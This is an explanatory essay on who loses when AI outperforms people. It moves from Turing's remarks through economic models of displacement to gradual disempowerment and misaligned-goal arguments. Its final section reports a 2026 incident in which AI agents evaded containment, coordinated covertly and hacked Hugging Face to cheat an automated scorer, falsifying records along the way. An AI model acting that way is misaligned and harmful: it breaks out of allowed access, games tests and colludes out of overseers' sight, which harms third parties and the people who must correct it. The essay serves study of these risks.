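# When AI outperforms people: is all of humanity threatened, or only some people?

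## What the question asks and where it came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems outperform skilled people at a growing number of tasks, meaning that they do those tasks better, faster or more cheaply than the people who are best at them. People who agree that this is happening disagree about who loses. The subgroup view is that only the people whom AI outperforms lose, and everyone else gains. The whole-humanity view is that AI harms humanity as a whole once it outperforms people at enough tasks. The ownership view is that those who own or control AI gain and most other people lose, including many whom AI has not outperformed at any task.

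The dispute is about as old as the electronic computer. In October 1946 Viscount Mountbatten, the British naval commander, announced in a widely reported speech that a "revolution of the mind" was coming. Oxford University Press' *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018) collects what journalists wrote about the new machines over the next few years. Some wrote that humans might die out as "victims of their own brain products". Others expected thinking machines to make many essential workers redundant, or to leave people pushing buttons for an "aristocracy of super-minds". These are rough early versions of all three views, though the "super-minds" could be either people or machines.

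Alan Turing, the mathematician whose 1936 work supplied the theory of the universal computer, gave both main answers between 1947 and 1951, sometimes in the same paragraph.

### Turing's two answers

In his *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing told the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), which he had designed at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. A "computer" was then a person who did calculations for a living. Turing expected the ACE to do the work of about 10,000 of them, and large-scale calculation by hand to die out. He said the people who worked with the machine would divide into masters, who devise its instructions, and servants, who feed it cards and fix faulty parts. In time, the machine would replace both. Mechanical limbs and sense organs would take over the servants' work. The machine would also take over the masters' work, because once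 a technique becomes routine, someone can write instructions that let the machine carry it out by itself.

In this passage, Turing worried about how the masters would respond. They might refuse to give up their jobs, and would then surround their work with mystery and "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this reaction "a very real danger". He described the replacement itself without alarm, and expected the ACE to create work for a great number of able mathematicians, who would have to prepare problems for it and prove how large its errors could be. This is more or less the subgroup view, with the complication that the losing group may be powerful enough to obstruct everyone else's gains.

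In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for the Laboratory, Turing listed the reasons why people deny that machines could ever show intelligence. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind can have rivals in intellectual power. He added that intellectual people feel this as much as others do because "they have more to lose". But his next point suggests that everyone stands to lose something. He said that everyone who admits the possibility finds it very disagreeable, and he compared it to the prospect of another animal species superseding us.

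Two years later, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the paper that introduced the test now named after him, Turing called this attitude the "heads in the sand" objection: thinking machines would have dreadful consequences, so let us hope and believe that there cannot be any. He wrote that people like to think man is superior to the rest of creation, and like it best if man is necessarily superior, because then he cannot lose "his commanding position". He expected this feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. He thought the objection too weak to need refuting. "Consolation would be more appropriate", he wrote, and suggested that people look for it in the transmigration of souls.

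The objection is a bad argument that machines cannot think, because it infers what is true from what would be pleasant. Turing was right not to spend time on it. But he did not dispute its premise that the consequences would be dreadful, and the consolation he suggested is something people usually offer for a real loss. This report is about whether the consequences would be dreadful, and for whom.

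Turing considered both answers in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk on the BBC's Third Programme on 15 May 1951. In one, the loss falls on the whole species. He said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do, and that even if we could keep such machines down by turning off the power at the right moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Being overtaken by the pig or the rat would humiliate us in the same way, he said, but nobody expects that for several million years, and the machines are much closer. He thought that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. The harm he described is a loss of position, which the whole species would suffer by being overtaken, even if nothing else got worse and people could still turn the machines off.

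Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a discussion programme made in Manchester. It takes the opposite view about work and makes a much stronger claim about the machines' power. Turing predicted great opposition from intellectuals afraid for their jobs, but thought they would probably be mistaken, because there would be plenty to do in keeping one's intelligence up to the standard the machines set. (A handwritten addition to his typescript says people would also be busy trying to understand what the machines were trying to say.) A few lines later, the machines have outstripped "our feeble powers", they sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and we should expect them "to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872. This reverses the subgroup view, because the group that feared for its work still has plenty to do while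 humanity as a whole loses control.

### How seriously to take him

Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers as *The Essential Turing*, called the ending of that talk hackneyed by now and "comic-strip stuff", but in the next sentence he credited the same images with showing how well Turing grasped the potential of the universal machine at a time when the only computers in existence were minuscule. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written on Turing, described his response to panic about machines as gentle mockery with a serious edge. Oxford University Press similarly says that Turing made fun of both the optimists and the pessimists, and signalled his irony by citing a satirical novel.

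The jokes may have had a narrower target, though. Intellectuals appear nearly every time Turing raises the subject: as the masters in 1947, as the people with more to lose in 1948, as the people most attached to human superiority in 1950, and as the worried job-holders of 1951. There was also a quarrel in the background. In November 1946 Charles Darwin, the director of the National Physical Laboratory and a grandson of the naturalist, had assured readers of *The Times* that the new machines would in no way replace thought. Three months later Turing told a room full of mathematicians that the masters could be replaced, like the servants. On this reading, the remarks satirize people who hold power because of their supposedly superior minds. The machines would humble those people, but everyone else might benefit, since machines that ordinary individuals own and bring up like children would spread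 power more evenly.

That reading fits the 1947 lecture well, and it is hard to explain the gibberish any other way. It fits the talk of 15 May 1951 less well. "As a species" is a strange phrase for someone who means only professors and civil servants, and pigs and rats would not overtake only the educated. The hopeful part also depends on who owns the machines, which is the point that people who hold the ownership view dispute.

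The tone is weaker evidence than the commentators' attention to it might suggest, because a satirist can believe his own premises. The joke about masters hiding behind gibberish is only funny if a machine really could do their jobs.

### The 2014 article

The fields at the centre of the present dispute come from a 2014 newspaper article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. They imagined AI that beats the financial markets, invents more than human researchers do and manipulates people better than human leaders can. A 2018 piece from Oxford University Press reports that newspapers on both sides of the Atlantic carried the warning that creating AI might be "the last" thing humans ever do. The piece groups the four with the people Turing was mocking, and argues that progress since 1952 had been so slow that the time for planning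 was still far off. AI now outperforms experts in mathematics and in persuasion, so the argument from slow progress looks much weaker, whether or not the warning was right.

There is still a gap between the authors' list and their warning. Each item on the list names a defeated group: traders, researchers, leaders. A reader can accept every item without seeing a threat to everyone else. Savers may not care whose trades earned their pensions, and a cure is just as useful whoever found it. The leaders are harder to dismiss, because a leader whom a machine has manipulated is doing what the machine steers her towards, and it is unclear what the public gets in exchange. But the defeat of several groups of specialists does not imply the ruin of the species without further premises, and the case for the subgroup view starts from that gap.

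### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI outperforms people in some field, say the discovery of new drugs.
2. The results that AI produces in that field still serve human values.
3. If the results in a field serve human values, then humanity as a whole suffers no harm from machines producing them.
4. So AI's success in that field does not harm humanity as a whole.
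5. The people whom AI outperforms do lose, in work, income or standing.
6. So they are the only losers.

Someone who holds the subgroup view accepts all six, and is prepared to run the argument again for the next field, and the next.

People who hold the whole-humanity view object to different parts of the argument. Some deny step 2 because they expect the results to drift away from what people value as machines become more capable. Others accept every good result but deny step 3. They fear the loss of collective control, the ability of people together to steer, correct or stop what shapes their future, which no single field produces. They can also object to applying the argument repeatedly. A company can hand any one of its departments to a contractor and still control itself, but it loses that control if it hands over all of them, including the one that supervises the contractors, even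 if each handover looked harmless at the time.

Defenders of the ownership view dispute step 6. A café owner whom no machine has outperformed at anything still loses business if AI replaces the office workers who were her customers. These defenders often deny step 2 as well, because they think the results serve the values of whoever paid for the system. Step 5 is open to doubt from the other side, since Turing said in 1951 that intellectuals would probably be wrong to fear for their jobs.

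Step 6 does not follow from the earlier steps either. Any number of bystanders could be worse off even if humanity as a whole comes to no harm. To conclude that only the defeated group is threatened, the argument needs the further premise that everyone outside that group gains or at least breaks even. The plausibility of that premise will vary a good deal between drugs and, say, finance.

### Three senses of harm to humanity

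Steps 3 and 4 both depend on what it means to harm humanity as a whole, and people use the phrase in at least three senses. They may mean that nearly every person ends up worse off. They may mean that total losses exceed total gains, even if most people come out ahead. Or they may mean that people lose collective control, whatever happens to anyone's welfare in the meantime.

Suppose an island of 100 people lets an AI system run its fishery. If 95 islanders lose one unit of welfare each and the five who own the system gain 30 each, total welfare rises by 55 units (150 minus 95), even though nearly everyone is worse off. In a second case, cheaper fish gives 95 islanders one unit each, but five fishermen lose their living and 30 units each. The total falls by 55, although nearly everyone is better off. In both cases, the islanders can still vote the system out the next day. In a third case,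 all 100 islanders gain one unit, but the island loses control of its food because nobody can any longer run the fishery, overrule the system or switch it off.

In the version with the ruined fishermen, the people whom the machine outperformed lose and everyone else gains, which matches the subgroup view. Yet the islanders as a whole lose more than they gain. So even if the subgroup view is true, whether it is reassuring depends on how much the losers lose and whether anyone compensates them.

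The version with the five owners illustrates the ownership view, and someone who looked only at the island's total would report a success. In the version without control, no islander has anything to complain about yet, but that changes if the system begins to overfish and nobody can correct it. Some would call the lack of control a harm already, and others only the risk of one.

All the figures depend on measuring a fisherman's ruin and a neighbour's cheaper dinner on the same scale. Nobody knows how to do that precisely, so the adding-up sense is the hardest to apply in real cases.

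### What "serving human values" means

The argument depends mostly on step 2. An outcome serves human values when the people it affects would endorse it if they were informed and free from manipulation. This test is stricter than asking whether a product sells or whether a system followed its operator's instructions. It is also hard to apply, for two reasons.

One issue is whose values count. If everyone affected must endorse the outcome, a single objector has a veto, and step 2 conflicts with step 5, because the people whom AI has outperformed will presumably object. Some may endorse a change that hurts them. A radiologist can think a more accurate machine should read the scans, since more patients will live, and still be sorry about her job. But an argument about whole professions can hardly assume that everyone in them will be so generous. If a majority is enough, results can serve human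 values while ruining a minority, as on the island with the fishermen. And if people's values count in proportion to what they can pay, which is roughly how markets work, then a trading system that enriches its clients at the expense of the people on the other side of its trades easily counts as serving human values. A defender of the ownership view will then say that "human values" just means the values of customers.

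The other difficulty is whether to go by what people want or by what they would value on reflection. A video feed that keeps someone watching until two in the morning gives him what he wants every few seconds, but at breakfast he may say he would rather not have watched it. The definition goes by what he would value on reflection, which seems right. But no one can observe what a person would endorse in circumstances that do not exist, so somebody has to judge, and people who claim to know what others would want if only they understood have often used that claim to overrule them.

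Going by what people actually want avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because a system that is persuasive enough can pass the test by changing what they want. Asking people afterwards whether the results serve their values would then tell us very little, since the system would have made them content with those results.

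## The view that only the people outperformed lose

People who pay for work usually want the result and care less about who produces it. A patient wants the cure, a mathematician wants the proof, and someone with a contract in a foreign language wants to know what she is signing. If a machine does the work better or more cheaply, they get more of what they want.

The French economist Frédéric Bastiat made this argument about machines and imports in the 1840s. In Bastiat's *Abundance and Scarcity* (1845), everyone has two opposed interests. As a seller, a person wants his own product to be scarce, because then it is expensive. As a buyer, he wants everything to be plentiful. Bastiat asked what would happen if each kind of wish came true. If sellers had their way, frost would kill every vineyard but one's own, and sail would replace steam. If buyers had their way, there would be good harvests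 and a stream of new inventions. So he identified the buyers' interest with the public's and called the sellers' wishes "antisocial". He included physicians, whose living a few simple remedies would destroy. He liked to believe that they would welcome a universal cure anyway, though only by forgetting for a moment that they were physicians. (Turing was less charitable about experts in that position.)

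Bastiat argued in *Economic Harmonies* that sellers gain too, because they are also buyers. The gain from a better way of producing something goes to consumers, he wrote, and "the consumers are all mankind". He imagined a copyist who sells four manuscripts at 15 each and then discovers printing. Competition forces the price of a book down to 10, but he now sells six for the same hours of work, so he still takes in 60. As a producer he is no better off, but like everyone else he pays a third less for books, and he pays less for cotton when somebody finds a better way to spin it.

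On this account, even the people whom a machine outperforms lose in only one trade and gain in all the others. A translator whose work dries up may live longer because of a drug that AI discovered. But Bastiat assumes that his copyist owns the press and that readers buy exactly enough extra books to keep his income the same. Someone who loses her work to a company's AI can't count on either.

### Ten translators

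Suppose ten translators earn 40 each, so their clients pay 400 in total. Then an AI system does all the same work at a total cost of 20, and its supplier passes on the whole saving, so the clients gain 380. The translators find other work at 25 each, so they lose 15 each, or 150 in total. The clients could compensate the translators in full and still be 230 better off.

The change therefore passes the compensation test, which requires only that the winners could repay the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they do. According to the encyclopedia article *Welfare Economics*, the economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed the test in a short note in 1939. He was replying to Roy Harrod, who had discussed Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws, its tariffs on imported grain. Harrod argued that one could say the community gained more than the landlords lost only by treating everyone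 affected as equal in some sense. Kaldor replied that nobody had to compare one person's happiness with another's if the gainers could more than compensate the losers. But the test avoids that comparison only by counting money instead, and 15 may matter more to a translator than 38 does to the law firm that used to hire her.

If the translators instead find no other paid work, they lose all 400 while the clients still gain only 380, so the change fails the test by 20. The AI is as good and as cheap as before, and the result differs only because the translators don't find other work.

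If each translator can earn *w* elsewhere, the clients gain 400 − 20 and the translators lose 400 − 10*w*, so the net gain is 10*w* − 20. The old fee of 400 drops out because it was only a payment from one group to the other. Society gains the translators' time and pays 20 for it. The net gain is 230 when *w* is 25 and zero when *w* is 2. When *w* is zero, the ten translators are idle and society loses the 20 it spent on the AI. With *w* at 25, even a free AI would raise the net gain only from 230 to 250, whereas halving *w* would cut it to 105.

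The sums leave out any value in what the translators do next, even if it isn't a job. A translator who is glad to retire or to look after her grandchildren has not lost the full 40. The sums also leave out new clients attracted by the lower price. Someone who would have paid 22 for one translator's worth of work, but not 40, gains 20 when the price falls to 2, and one such client is enough to close the gap. Another omission is a possible loss to people whom no machine has outperformed, because the ten translators may push down pay in whatever work they move to.

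### Whether the winners pay

A change can pass the compensation test even if the winners pay the losers nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) think it is too easy for their profession to say only that progress can make everybody better off, without saying how. They imagine a world where people can buy insurance before they know whether they will be innovators or workers. The innovators would then pay the workers under contract, and new technology would have no losers. So on their account, a complete market would have provided compensation, and people who oppose compensation in the name of free markets have misunderstood how an ideal market would work.

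Nobody sells such insurance. It is hard to write a contract about a machine that no one has thought of yet, and by the time people can describe the risk, it is likely enough that the premium would be high. Innovators would be the natural insurers, but they know more than workers about what is coming, and they would have little reason to innovate if they had to give away all their gains.

Redistribution by governments can also fail. Taxes and transfers might reduce output so much that the workers end up worse off. The winners may resist too. Each innovator adds only a little to inequality, so each has a reason to avoid taxes and lobby for exemptions, even if innovators as a group would be wiser to keep workers content. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that workers who lose and get too little back are rational to oppose the technology, as were the Luddites, who opposed textile machinery in England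 around 1800.

These reasons to expect that winners will often fail to pay are weaker evidence than a record of how often they have failed. The two economists also think the obstacles may be smaller than they look. They doubt that Bill Gates would have worked much less if he had known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. And if machines can eventually replace labour, the gains should go to whatever remains in fixed supply, such as land, which a government can tax without reducing its supply.

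Someone who holds the subgroup view can accept all this, since it already counts the translators as losers. A historical point in the same paper is more of a problem for the view. During the industrial revolution, workers eventually shared in the gains, partly because public education gave them skills that innovators needed. Once machines are smart enough, innovators may have no reason to support spending on public education. The recovery of earlier generations of workers is therefore weaker evidence about AI than it first appears.

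Full repayment may also have to cover more than lost pay. Korinek (2019), in *Integrating Ethical Values and Economic Value to Steer Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a job comes with friends, structure, meaning, status and a sense of belonging, none of which a person can buy separately. Suppose all ten translators find work at 25. The surplus of 230 comes to 23 for each translator. If each would need more than 23, on top of her lost pay, to make up for no longer being a translator, the change fails the test. Korinek concludes that society owes something to the people whose jobs it gave up for long-run gains, and that money is only part of what it owes. He does not conclude that society should reject such changes, because those gains may be large.

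### Comparative advantage

Whether displaced people find other work therefore matters a great deal. Comparative advantage gives defenders of the subgroup view a general reason to expect that they will. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if she gives up less by doing it than others would, even if she is no better than anyone else at any task. The idea goes back to the economist David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain trade between countries.

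Economics writer Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion, 2024; reposted with clarifications in 2026) applies comparative advantage to AI that beats people at every task. Suppose a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces only $200 in that hour and would produce less at anything else. If the AI sees the patient and the human does other work, together they produce less than $1,200. If the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, they produce $2,200. The human therefore keeps the medical work, even though the AI is five times better at it.

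The example works only because the computing power can't do both jobs. If someone could cheaply add a second machine, it would see the patient too. Smith replies that abundant AI would make society richer, which would raise demand for AI's best uses and therefore the cost of diverting it to its worst ones. He worries more about competition for things that people and machines both need. AI could become so valuable that its owners bid up the price of energy until other people can't afford fuel or even food. He thinks governments would probably prevent this, and that most bottlenecks in making chips don't involve energy. Still, in 2026 he recommended laws to stop data centres from taking too much energy and land.

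Even if computing power stays scarce, comparative advantage guarantees some trade but not a living wage. A former translator might have a comparative advantage in checking restaurant menus and earn 3 for it. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* describes a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. That cost is 2 for each of the ten translators, so anyone who stayed in the trade could charge 2 for work that used to bring in 40. The model is compatible with Smith's argument, since both make human wages depend on the price of computing power. They differ on how cheap it will get.

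### The horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whom comparative advantage failed to save. *You are not a horse* (Albrecht, 2026) reports that the United States had 4.3 million horses in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. Their numbers grew for decades alongside the railways, so in 1900 engines appeared to be good for horses. By 1960, only about 3 million farm horses and mules were left. They could still pull things, but their work no longer covered the cost of keeping them once motor vehicles offered a better use for their stable land and their keepers' time.

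People, like horses, have a cost of upkeep, but the economics blogger Maxwell Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives several reasons why people might fare better than horses did. He says engines were about a hundred times better than horses at every task, whereas AI's lead varies greatly from task to task, which leaves room for people to specialise. People can also use new technology, while a horse can't drive a tractor. And people, unlike horses, own the machines and will spend part of the proceeds on things that other people make. Tabarrok admits that specialising does not guarantee good pay, because the price of what people produce could fall faster than their output rises.

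His readers objected to the point about specialising. One wrote that a buyer needs an engine only to be the better purchase for the task at hand, even if its lead over people varies from task to task. Another argued that raising a human worker takes about 20 years and starting another AI takes about 20 minutes, so there may never be a shortage of AI for people to relieve. A third said that a human runs on 100 watts, and asked what would happen if better AI ran on 10. These objections seem right wherever people can add more AI cheaply, which is the case Smith's condition excludes. They don't address Tabarrok's point about ownership, although that point will reassure mainly people who own something.

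### Work that people want from people

Some economists have a more direct reason to expect that people will still have paid work. Albrecht argues that when AI makes something cheaper, buyers spend the saving on something else, which may involve more human labour. In the United States, the industries that buy the most software pay 67 percent of their value added to workers, compared with 55 percent in those that buy the least. For people to lose their work as horses did, he says, human labour would have to disappear from everything anyone buys. If 85 percent of spending went to AI and human labour made up at least 30 percent of the rest, labour would still receive at least 4.5 percent of income (0.15 × 0.30).

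That is a very high bar for a collapse. By the same standard, the number of horses never collapsed either, since there were still millions of them in 1960. If labour's share is now about 60 percent, a fall to 4.5 percent would leave total pay unchanged only if the economy grew about thirteenfold. Albrecht grants that 4.5 percent is no utopia, and he is right that pay can rise while labour's share falls. But the 85, 15 and 30 percent figures are assumptions, and we can't work out from the calculation whether a translator will earn a living.

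Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* that people would keep spending money on human work. He expects growth in what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, hospitality, live performance and other work where the customer is partly paying for a human being. People want different things as they get richer, and Imas cites research that attributes over 75 percent of the historical shift between sectors to rising incomes rather than changing prices. He and Graelin Mandel also had people bid for art prints. Being one of a kind added 44 percent to the value of a human-made print, but only 21 percent to that of an AI-generated one.

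This is evidence that people value human origin, but art is a favourable case because its buyers often want exclusivity, which few people look for in a translated contract. The spending of today's rich also doesn't necessarily show what everyone will want later. One reply to Imas was that studying a rich person in medieval England would not have helped anyone predict how an American on $40,000 would spend money in 2026. Imas himself thinks labour's share of income may fall, and he worries about poorer countries that live by producing commodities for rich ones.

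Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), by the economist Philip Trammell, gives Imas's side its best mathematical argument before arguing against it. Let *K* be the quantity of machine-made goods and *L* the quantity of human work that people want for its own sake, and suppose satisfaction is

*u* = 10(1 − e^(−*K*)) + (1 − e^(−*L*)).

Machines can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction here, and people at most 1. But a good's price depends on how much satisfaction the last unit adds, and each additional machine-made good adds less. With *L* held at 1, labour receives about 9 percent of spending when *K* is 1, about 52 percent when *K* is 5, and about 99 percent when *K* is 10. So even a mild taste for human work can make it the most valuable thing in the economy, because everything else has become plentiful.

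Trammell still thinks that labour's share will probably fall towards zero, because other things besides human work will stay scarce, such as natural beaches and newly invented products. Wars, lawsuits and advertising can also absorb any amount of machinery, since each side wants more than the other. People's time is limited too, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take a ride with a human driver even if it is free, and a concert takes up an evening that she could have spent on something better. Albrecht answers that labour's share would fall towards zero only if this happened in every kind of human work at once.

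That is a fair reply to the claim that labour's share will reach zero, but the subgroup view depends on what displaced people can earn. Trammell says that in the simplest models wages rise even as labour's share falls, which would help the translators. He also thinks the competition for people's time could drive wages to zero. He adds that a few star entertainers could keep labour's share from falling while everyone else's pay shrinks relative to the economy. In that case, the economists who expect human work to stay valuable could be right about the total, but the ten translators might still not find work at 25.

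## The view that humanity as a whole loses

People who hold the whole-humanity view expect everyone to lose in the end, even those who benefit at first, such as clients who get cheaper translations. They think this could happen in two ways. AI could pursue goals nobody intended and be too capable for anyone to correct. Or humanity could slowly lose collective control as institutions come to need people less, which is called gradual disempowerment. This second process involves no revolt by machines and begins with people losing their work in one occupation after another, such as translation.

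### Ten occupations

In a simple example, a population is split evenly among ten occupations, and AI takes them over one at a time. Each takeover benefits everyone by 1 unit through cheaper goods, but the workers in that occupation lose 9. After the first takeover, those workers are at −8 and everyone else is at +1. After all ten, each person has gained 10 and lost 9 once, for a net gain of 1.

A long series of losses to particular groups need not add up to a loss for humanity as a whole. If each change passes the compensation test, meaning the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, and the changes don't affect one another, then their combined effect is a gain.

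Now suppose the workers lost only 9 because they had other jobs to go to. A translator could become a receptionist, and a receptionist could become a driver. When AI takes over the last occupation, nobody has another job to go to, and everyone's loss rises from 9 to 12. Each person has still gained only 10, so everyone ends at −2.

In this version, nine in ten people gain from each of the first nine rounds and might well vote for it. After those rounds, people in the first nine occupations are at 0 and those in the tenth are at +9. The tenth round then takes everyone down to −2.

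A cost of 12 from the start would also leave everyone at −2, by simple addition. But the first round would then fail the compensation test, because the workers would lose 12 and the whole population would gain only 10, counting each occupation as one person. Rounds that each look worthwhile can leave everyone worse off only if their losses interact, as they do when a later round destroys the jobs that made earlier losses bearable. As an illustration rather than a forecast, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) sketches a simple model with a similar shape, in which wages grow for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

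In the case of the ten occupations, people could easily avoid the loss by stopping after nine, if they were still able to stop by then. The argument about gradual disempowerment is about whether they would be.

### How institutions come to need people less

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large institutions serve people for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people's work and thought, so they have a reason to keep people fed, educated and reasonably content. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has held in every society so far.

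In the economy, the dependence works through wages. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and pay for labour has made up around 60 percent of GDP for over a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because she earns a living, and farmers, lorry drivers and baristas supply it because they earn a living that way, whether or not they care about her. If AI does the work, the wages stop, and companies have less reason to make what she wants. Competition pushes companies to replace people with AI even if their managers dislike it, because a firm that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't. Some of the effect comes early, because people stop investing in learning or teaching a skill once they expect AI to take it over, and this makes the takeover more likely.

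In the milder outcome, people live well on dividends or state payments while a growing share of economic activity has nothing to do with them. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, as Noah Smith also fears. Some people would still earn wages from the relational work that Imas describes, but nurses and musicians who mostly serve one another would have little influence over the rest of the economy.

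Governments depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues connect this dependence to the spread of public schooling and political rights, since states needed educated workers and motivated armies. Even a dictator needs people to staff his police, and police officers sometimes refuse orders. Taxes on profits from AI could replace taxes on wages, and surveillance and autonomous weapons could replace many of the officers. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

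The real-world evidence for this step comes from rentier states, which fund themselves from oil or similar income and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is an exception, since it was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. But it still taxed Norwegians and needed them to run its ministries, courts and army, so it is weak evidence about a state that can do without people altogether.

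The argument about culture borrows from evolutionary theory. Ideas have always needed people to spread them. An idea that ruins the people who hold it tends to disappear along with them, and this has put a rough limit on how harmful a culture can become. If AI systems write, choose and pass on most of what circulates, ideas can spread whether or not they are good for people. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and that text became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

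Sydney did little harm, and it spread largely because people found it fascinating. The old limit didn't protect people very well, since ideologies that depended entirely on human believers have killed millions. Of the three mechanisms, the cultural one has the least evidence.

Losing influence over the economy, the state or culture makes it harder for people to recover influence over the others, so these institutions may not keep each other in check. This can happen even if every AI system does exactly what its operator asked. For example, someone who thinks AI threatens only some people would recommend that the state tax AI profits and pay everyone an income to make up for lost wages. But citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If the state also regulates what AI may say, to protect the culture, it gains more power over what voters hear. Companies that profit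 from automation can also spend the money on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

The argument better explains why most people would lose than why everyone would. If a few owners still control the AI systems, they haven't been disempowered, and the outcome fits the ownership view instead. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems would do too much, too fast and in too complicated a way for anyone to oversee, so owners would hand over their decisions too. That is plausible for a company with close competitors, but less so for a monopolist, which could slow down and check what its systems were doing.

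### Whether people would resist

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual disempowerment scenario leaves out politics. He argues that its feedback only makes things worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Following the historian Alex Roland, he says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

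Jedlička also points out that people react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of powerful AI could set off large conflicts before the AI arrives, a break he calls a social singularity. People in the tenth occupation who can see what happened to the other nine have good reason to organise.

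He is right that a forecast without resistance is incomplete, but the conflicts he expects could have many outcomes, some of them bad. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but they doubt it, because AI would weaken protest and bargaining power while giving people more to protest about. So the disagreement is largely about timing. A strike works while the employer still needs the strikers, and a majority that keeps gaining until the ninth round may not want to strike before then.

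### The gorilla problem

The faster way for everyone to lose is for humans to lose control of their future to machines much more intelligent than they are, which could happen without anyone losing a job. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2014 article, asks whether humans can keep that control and calls this the gorilla problem in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). Gorillas are stronger than people but less intelligent, and their survival now depends on what people do. Most of the people who cleared their forests wanted the land and had nothing against gorillas.

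The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives an influential explanation of why such machines might do harm. He argues that intelligence doesn't determine what a system aims at, so a very capable system could have almost any goal. But nearly all goals are easier to reach with more money, energy and computing power, and with nobody able to switch the system off. A machine with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore come into conflict with people over resources and control.

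Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that developers don't write an AI system's goals into it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well in training. The system may then be pursuing a goal that happened to produce good scores in training but leads to very different behaviour later. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone.

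Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, breaks the argument into three claims before criticising it: superhuman AI systems will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be terrible for people, and systems with such goals will be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by slowly accumulating power. In one of her examples, an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it has enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that blatantly harm society. This would harm the company's shareholders, as well as traders, translators and doctors with whom the AI never competed.

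Gorillas are an imperfect comparison, because they didn't design humans, test them or decide which ones to release. Developers can do all of this with AI, at least in principle, but the public learned in the summer of 2026 that the process can go very badly.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

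OpenAI let three researchers examine what the agents had done: two from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 agents joined the attack. By pooling their work, they achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have.

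The agents were trying to get a passing grade. Many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the permitted way, so agents looked for a way to cheat. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They thought it would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't, and many of them had already found the right answer days earlier.

This is good evidence that capable agents can pursue goals their developers didn't intend and do harm that nobody asked for. Misunderstanding wasn't the main problem, since agents described the attack as unethical and outside their task in the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Over 90 percent of those active on the board at the time quickly joined anyway. A few refused. One stopped because it had no authorisation, but resumed after another agent posted "GO".

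The incident also showed gaps in human oversight. One OpenAI team had noticed the message-board activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't know what the activity meant. The company's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

On the other hand, OpenAI stopped the agents once it knew about the attack, and it locked away the model mainly responsible. Wijk and colleagues report no plan to seize power, and the attempts they saw to falsify records were meant to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI had also left off several safeguards it uses in its public products. It says the monitoring system it had in place by late August, after studying the attack, would have caught the activity more than a day before the break-in. In later tests, it also found that running the agents in its ChatGPT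 setup could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Those are the company's own figures, and the outside investigators had no mandate to check its safeguards.

They also didn't examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. They had so many transcripts to analyse that they relied on an OpenAI model that had itself taken part in the attack, and they said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of misbehaviour across the major AI companies.

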